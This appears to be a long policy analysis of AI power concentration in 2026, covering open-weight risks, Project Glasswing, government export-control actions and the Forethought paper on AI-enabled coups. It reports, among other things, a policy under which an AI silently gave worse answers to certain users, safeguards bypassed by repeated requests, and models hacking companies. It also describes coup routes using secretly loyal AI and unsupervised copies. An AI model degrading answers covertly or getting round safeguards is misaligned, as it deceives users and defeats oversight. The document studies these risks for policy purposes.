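Developers of open models have tried to limit the danger. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot left hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model still solved 81% of the problems on the company's own test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often undo such training. In its tests,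 repeating a refused request was enough to get past DeepSeek's model.

Zuckerberg accepts in his short-term proposals that the government needs a head start. He wants labs to give it unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before labs release the finished models to the public. This is sensible, but it means some institutions would have the strongest AI before everyone else. It is also in tension with his warning that governments might use an advantage over citizens to oppress them.

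### Biology, where defense is slower

Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical weapons differently. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a large scale, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He would control the physical materials, which he thinks are easier to regulate than knowledge, and speed up the approval of new drugs and vaccines. He would change course if harmful cases began to appear.

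Amodei expects attackers to have a large advantage in biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a virus that causes a pandemic, while a defense takes years even when it goes well. A vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and injected billions of times, and AI can shorten only some of those steps. He wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says these tests, rather than prior assumptions, should settle whether open models add risk.

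The history Zuckerberg cites is evidence that few people want to commit such attacks. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if AI gave people the necessary skill, because lacking it may have stopped some of them. His plan to change course also works only for hosted models. Meta could remove a dangerous agent from its servers the same day, but after publishing a model's weights it could only stop publishing new ones. For biology, the case for testing before release is therefore much stronger than the case for waiting to see what happens.

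### A system that improves itself

Near the end of his essay, Zuckerberg raises a problem that threatens his whole argument. An AI system able to improve itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. It could then produce more intelligence than everyone else combined while running on a small part of the world's compute.

Suppose such a system has a share *s* of the world's compute and gets *k* times as much out of each chip as everyone else does. It outweighs the others when

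*ks* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 100, it needs only about 1% (1/101) of the world's compute. In mid-2026 that was roughly 310,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than each of the five largest developers was using at the end of 2025.

Zuckerberg offers two ways to keep a balance. Several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time, or companies could build so much compute that people direct the large majority of it even after some goes to self-improvement. But a majority is not enough if a self-improving system uses compute 100 times as effectively as people do. With 10% of the compute, it would still outweigh people directing the other 90% by about 11 to one. The balance would return only if people's agents quickly got the same improvements, and the lab that made the improvements would decide whether to share them.

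The lag of open models then matters much more than it does now. Say the leading system doubles its efficiency every *d* months and everyone else gets each improvement *L* months later. The leader's advantage is

*k* = 2^(*L*/*d*).

How much a four-month lag matters depends on how fast the leader improves. With a doubling every year, *k* is about 1.26, and the leader would need 44% of the world's compute to outweigh everyone else. With a doubling every month, *k* is 16, and the leader would need only 6%.

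Zuckerberg also argues that billions of people will not adopt agents they can't trust, so wide adoption would prove that labs had learned to make AI follow people's interests. But experience with social media suggests that people can use a product every day even if it does not serve them well. Frazier points out that Zuckerberg promised in 2012 to strengthen personal relationships, and that Americans now spend more time online and less with one another. Seeing an agent plan recipes reliably also gives users little evidence of how a system would behave while redesigning itself.

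Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, makes a related objection. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that AI models, including Meta's, have hacked other companies on at least three recent occasions, and that Aguirre asks why Meta thinks anyone could control something far smarter. He wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI. Zuckerberg's plan does not include a pause, though he says labs should coordinate if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behavior.

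### Whether a few custodians would be safer

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay posted on a forum for discussing AI risk, defends concentrating control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) instead of distributing it widely. It argues that earlier balances of power lasted because rulers needed people's labor and loyalty, and because nobody could quickly invent new kinds of weapons. It argues that an AI that can design weapons or build better AI would remove both conditions. The essay compares wide access to such a system with giving everyone a gun that could turn into a nuclear bomb.

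The worry grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each has a probability *p* of attempting a catastrophe, and defenders stop a fraction *q* of the attempts. With *n* people, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *q*))^*n*.

If one person in a million would try to cause a catastrophe and defenders stop nobody, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.001% when ten people have access to the technology and 63% when a million do. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, the chance with a million people falls to 1%, but with a billion people a catastrophe is still almost certain. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but the example shows that if one person could use a technology to kill millions, Zuckerberg's argument requires defenders to do more than usually win.

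Stopping every attempt might require watching every laboratory, factory and data center. Whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that wide access was meant to prevent. The essay allows that many parties might run such a system together, using encryption and AI that anyone can inspect, to answer security questions without exposing people's private lives.

Its more unusual claim is that secure power makes people better. The writer argues that rulers have mostly done harm out of fear, greed or ignorance, and that a person with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, more wealth than he could use and honest advice whenever he wanted it. The writer estimates a 90% to 99% chance of a good outcome under one such ruler and a 1% to 10% chance of a terrible outcome.

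A reader replied that this amounts to saying the real dictatorship has never been tried, and that the powerful people in the essay's examples hurt others whenever it brought them profit or pleasure, so removing the need for profit would leave the pleasure. The writer answered that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism. No ruler has ever had absolute and secure power, so history can't settle the point, and the writer admits that the percentages are guesses. A 10% chance of permanent tyranny would be an enormous risk to take on purpose.

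The argument about weapons is much stronger than the argument about character, but it applies only to future systems. The writer thinks today's open-weight models, and perhaps the next generation, probably make the world safer, and would rather nobody built superintelligence until people understood it better. The writer therefore disagrees with Zuckerberg less than the title suggests, mainly about whether companies should keep widening access once models can design new weapons or improve themselves.

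Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons but objects to letting a few companies decide who may work with it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he cites a policy under which Anthropic's AI could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

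Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, warns that threats are often used to justify taking away freedoms. In *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, he recalls that there really were Soviet spies during the McCarthy era, and that Americans later judged the loss of liberty too great. He thinks nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-behaved AI, and doubts that people can reach a decentralized future by centralizing power first. But he concedes that the technology favors centralization. Personal computers were small and cheap, so they took power from the owners of mainframes, whereas AI improves by using ever larger data centers.

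Barak's examples involved threats that a society could survive while it debated them. An engineered pandemic might not leave time for debate, so his advice to test both the risks and the safeguards matters more than the historical comparison. That advice would be hard to follow if only the companies that built the strongest systems could examine them.

Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments, donors and companies, where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He expects safety to improve as more people look for mistakes, as it did in medicine and aviation. He admits that the commons could not match the largest labs' budgets. It would widen access from a few companies to perhaps thousands of researchers, which by the formula above adds far less risk than releasing a model to a billion people. Someone would still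 have to choose the researchers and could cut off their access, which no one can do to people who have already downloaded a model's weights.

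## Restricted access to the strongest models in 2026

A developer can also restrict a model to a chosen group. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks the White House was influencing who could join the group, and in June the government made Anthropic withdraw two newer models.

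### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the program, Project Glasswing, on April 7. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The company did not plan to release the model to the public, because it had no safeguards that could reliably stop people from using the model for attacks.

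In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

Anthropic chose the program's first members itself. The blogger thezvi writes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the White House later refused to let the company admit more organizations, at a time when the European Union was pressing for access for its own companies. Anthropic complied, although it was unclear whether the White House had the legal power to refuse.

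On June 2, after working with the government, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Members also had to meet its security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

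These criteria make sense for security, but they favor large organizations, since software that 100 million people depend on usually comes from a big vendor. The first group included three of the five hyperscalers, as well as the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with firms that had to wait. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, while OpenAI ran a similar two-tier system for its own models.

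### What the defenders fixed

The partners found flaws much faster than before. The May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla's surge of Firefox repairs came from this early access. It found over ten times as many flaws in one version of Firefox as it had two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model.

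Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for others.

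*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws about five months after the launch. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings but had reported fewer than 10% of them to maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat his count.

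Even with the higher figure, maintainers fixed about 21 flaws a week. Anthropic had reported roughly 2,500, and at that rate the remaining 2,100 would take another two years. In June the company expected many of its competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Many of the reports were recent and maintainers may speed up, but so far they have been fixing flaws too slowly to finish before then.

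In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures it won't explain. His denial is hard to reconcile with tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Garrity's mismatched totals support Schneier's objection to the unexplained figures.

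### The executive order and the June withdrawal

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified methods to test how well models can hack, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they let other trusted partners use it, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order calls this framework voluntary and says it must not be read as requiring a license.

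On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which passed risky questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to approved organizations.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening.

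The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon, which rents Anthropic much of its compute, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do forbidden hacking work. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the government had used export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". The government and Anthropic had been in conflict since March, when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and that dispute was in court.

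Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1 as part of what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes as a fragile truce. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organizations regained access to Mythos 5. The Commerce Department negotiated these terms in private, so other developers could not use them to work out what would trigger another order.

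OpenAI avoided such an order by agreeing in advance to limit access. On June 26 it gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release 12 days later.

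### Whether this is licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a license, though no law requires one. Officials set the standards a model must meet, help decide who gets early access, and approve its public release. Developers can refuse, but they have all seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

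Defenders of the administration can point out that OpenAI waited less than two weeks and that a government needs some way to stop a dangerous release. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes have to act against a model, perhaps even in Anthropic's case, but objects that one president can now do so without published rules or a court's review. For example, an official could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart without telling anyone else. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the public could not easily find out if it did.

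An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, explains that the controls have stayed informal because the president could not have created mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. An informal request avoids that obstacle because a court has nothing to overturn if the company agrees.

The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that officials were refusing to release details.

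Secrecy also helps companies that are already large. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the big developers have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer that plans to publish a model's weights has the most reason to know the rules beforehand, because it can't take the model back afterward as Anthropic did.

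A separate agreement between the administration and AI companies, the AI accord, covers some of what happens inside the labs. On December 3, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, and to put minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, which makes this a weaker check than an inspector who answers to Congress.

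### Public access and equal access

Public access to a model does not always include all of its capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic gives only to organizations it has vetted, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. They scored 74.6% and 75.3% respectively on a test of scientific work in a computer terminal, so the public version performs almost as well for most purposes. The difference appears in hacking and some areas of biology, where the public version's safeguards restrict its use.

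In August Anthropic began offering more defenders the results of Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have the model scan their code and suggest repairs, but could not give it their own instructions. A hospital, for example, can learn that its booking system has a flaw and get a proposed fix, but it can't ask the model to write an attack. This spreads much of the defensive benefit at little risk, but it leaves Anthropic and its partners to decide which questions the model answers.

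Since October 6 security professionals have been able to apply for more direct use through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which also absorbed the members of Glasswing:

| Tier | What users may do | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigate attacks and confirm suspected flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
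| Red Team Access | Attack systems with the owner's permission, to test them | Organizations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations only | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

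Access is much broader than in April, when 50 organizations had it. An independent researcher needs only a paid plan, a government ID and a description of her work. Mythos 5.2 is also cheaper, at $40 per million output tokens, compared with $125 for Mythos Preview once a partner's credits ran out. But even a highly skilled researcher can't get the tier for writing attacks unless she joins or founds a qualifying organization.

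### How far the labs are ahead of the public

The people with the fullest access work at the labs. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for at least several weeks before April 7. The public got Fable 5 nine weeks after that date, and security professionals outside Glasswing could apply for a less restricted Mythos model only after 26 weeks. There was also a long gap with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, and released in March 2023.

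The size of the capability gap between restricted and public models is harder to measure than how long it lasts. The clearest figure for Mythos is Mozilla's tenfold increase in flaws found, but it covers one program and one kind of work, and some of the increase may come from a more determined search.

Newer models have increased the amount of knowledge that only insiders have. In early December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding the methods. The White House has said that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat", but hardly anyone outside the two companies and a few governments can check that claim.

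Labs' private use of models before release adds to the lag of open-weight models. If a lab's staff get a model two months before the public, and open models trail the public ones by four months, people who rely on open weights are six months behind the staff. If the leading system doubled its efficiency every month, the two extra months would raise its efficiency advantage over open models from 16 times to 64 times. Nobody has reported improvement that fast, but a small group inside a lab would see it first.

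### How exclusive access could lead to a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, explains how such a group could turn its lead into political power. Seizing a country normally takes many helpers, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Advanced AI could do much of their work. The leaders of an AI project, or officials who control it, could run huge numbers of copies of the AI on the chips used to train it, and have them plan strategy, hack, persuade people and design weapons.

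If the AI could also do AI research, a lead of a few months might grow. The group could then increase its power in private until nobody could stop it. Forethought's paper also warns of AI systems that obey only one leader, and of systems that their makers secretly design to be loyal to them.

If four executives could run a model without safeguards or records, they could have 100,000 copies search for weaknesses in the networks of the army, the press and rival companies. An intelligence agency would need thousands of employees to do the same work, and some of them might object. Glasswing shows that part of this is already possible, since Anthropic privately knew of thousands of previously unknown flaws in the world's most widely used software, which it chose to report.

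Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose three remedies. Labs should share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions, such as different branches of government and other companies, so that no group has sole access to them. Inside a project, no single person should be able to direct the strongest systems, and several people should have to approve sensitive uses. Labs should also disclose what their models can do and how they use them, so that outsiders can notice a dangerous lead.

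By these standards, the American arrangements of 2026 are mixed. Glasswing gave about 200 organizations a capability that one company had held alone. The White House's refusal in the spring meant that Anthropic could not decide alone who joined. This divided authority, but not under any published rule. Transparency is the weakest part, because the framework is secret and the figures don't match. It is still unclear from these measures who inside a lab can run a model without its safeguards.

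One weakness in this account is that a group that could hack every network would still need people or machines to hold buildings and arrest opponents. The leading labs are also close in capability, and Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos within a year, so a lead would have to grow much faster than leads do today. The danger is therefore small with current models, but it would rise sharply if AI sped up AI research, and labs would find it hard to set up independent approvals while that was happening. The remedies also carry risks, because every institution that receives a dangerous capability can misuse it or have it stolen.

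Hadshar also points out that legal checks on power may remain in law but lose their effect. Anthropic's withdrawal shows one way this can happen. The executive order still contains its sentence ruling out licenses, and the courts are open, but a company with 90 minutes to comply has no time to argue its case first. American export law also exempts most of these decisions from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no order for a judge to examine. Congress kept all its powers, but the framework still had not been published.

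### Three ways to handle a dangerous capability

Releasing a dangerous capability to everyone works only if defenders can repair the damage at least as fast as attackers cause it. This is the weak point in Zuckerberg's argument that widely held AI systems would check one another. Much also depends on whether the developer releases the model's weights. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in an evening only because it had kept them.

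If the developer gives the capability to a chosen group, the members need to finish their repairs before others catch up. That suits hacking fairly well, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. It suits biology less, since a head start on finding dangerous viruses doesn't vaccinate anyone. The members also have to keep the capability safe. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance a month of letting a thief in. Over six months, the chance of at least one theft is

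1 − 0.999^(6*n*),

where *n* is the number of members. It comes to 26% with 50 members and 70% with 200. The rate is invented, but it shows why Anthropic set security requirements, and why each round of expansion should bring in defenders who will actually use the access.

Limiting access to a chosen group can also go wrong if the arrangement becomes permanent. Members gain an advantage over their competitors and have little reason to ask for it to end, and whoever picks them can reward friends. It would help if the developer published an end date, after which it must open the capability to all qualified applicants or explain why not, and if rejected applicants had an independent appeal. Anthropic moved in this direction when it opened its program to individuals in October, but it was not required to.

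A third possibility is to allow only a few such systems and have several institutions or countries jointly decide how people may use them. This could suit a capability that no repair can protect against. It would require those institutions or countries to be independent of one another, and a way to stop anyone else from building a similar system, perhaps through the few firms that make advanced chips.

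A stricter voting rule makes a takeover harder but also makes defensive uses easier to block. If four of five institutions must agree to each use, a plotter has to win over four of them, but any two can block an urgent defense. If three are enough, blocking takes three, but a plotter also needs only three. A president who appoints the heads of three institutions would then need nobody else's agreement.

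Sharing control of a few systems among many people would also concentrate the capability in the hands of the systems' operators. The operators could ignore the members' votes unless the members controlled the hardware too, for example by holding separate keys that the system needs to run. The members would also need to understand what they were approving. If they relied on the operator's own AI to explain each request, they could keep voting without really making the decisions.
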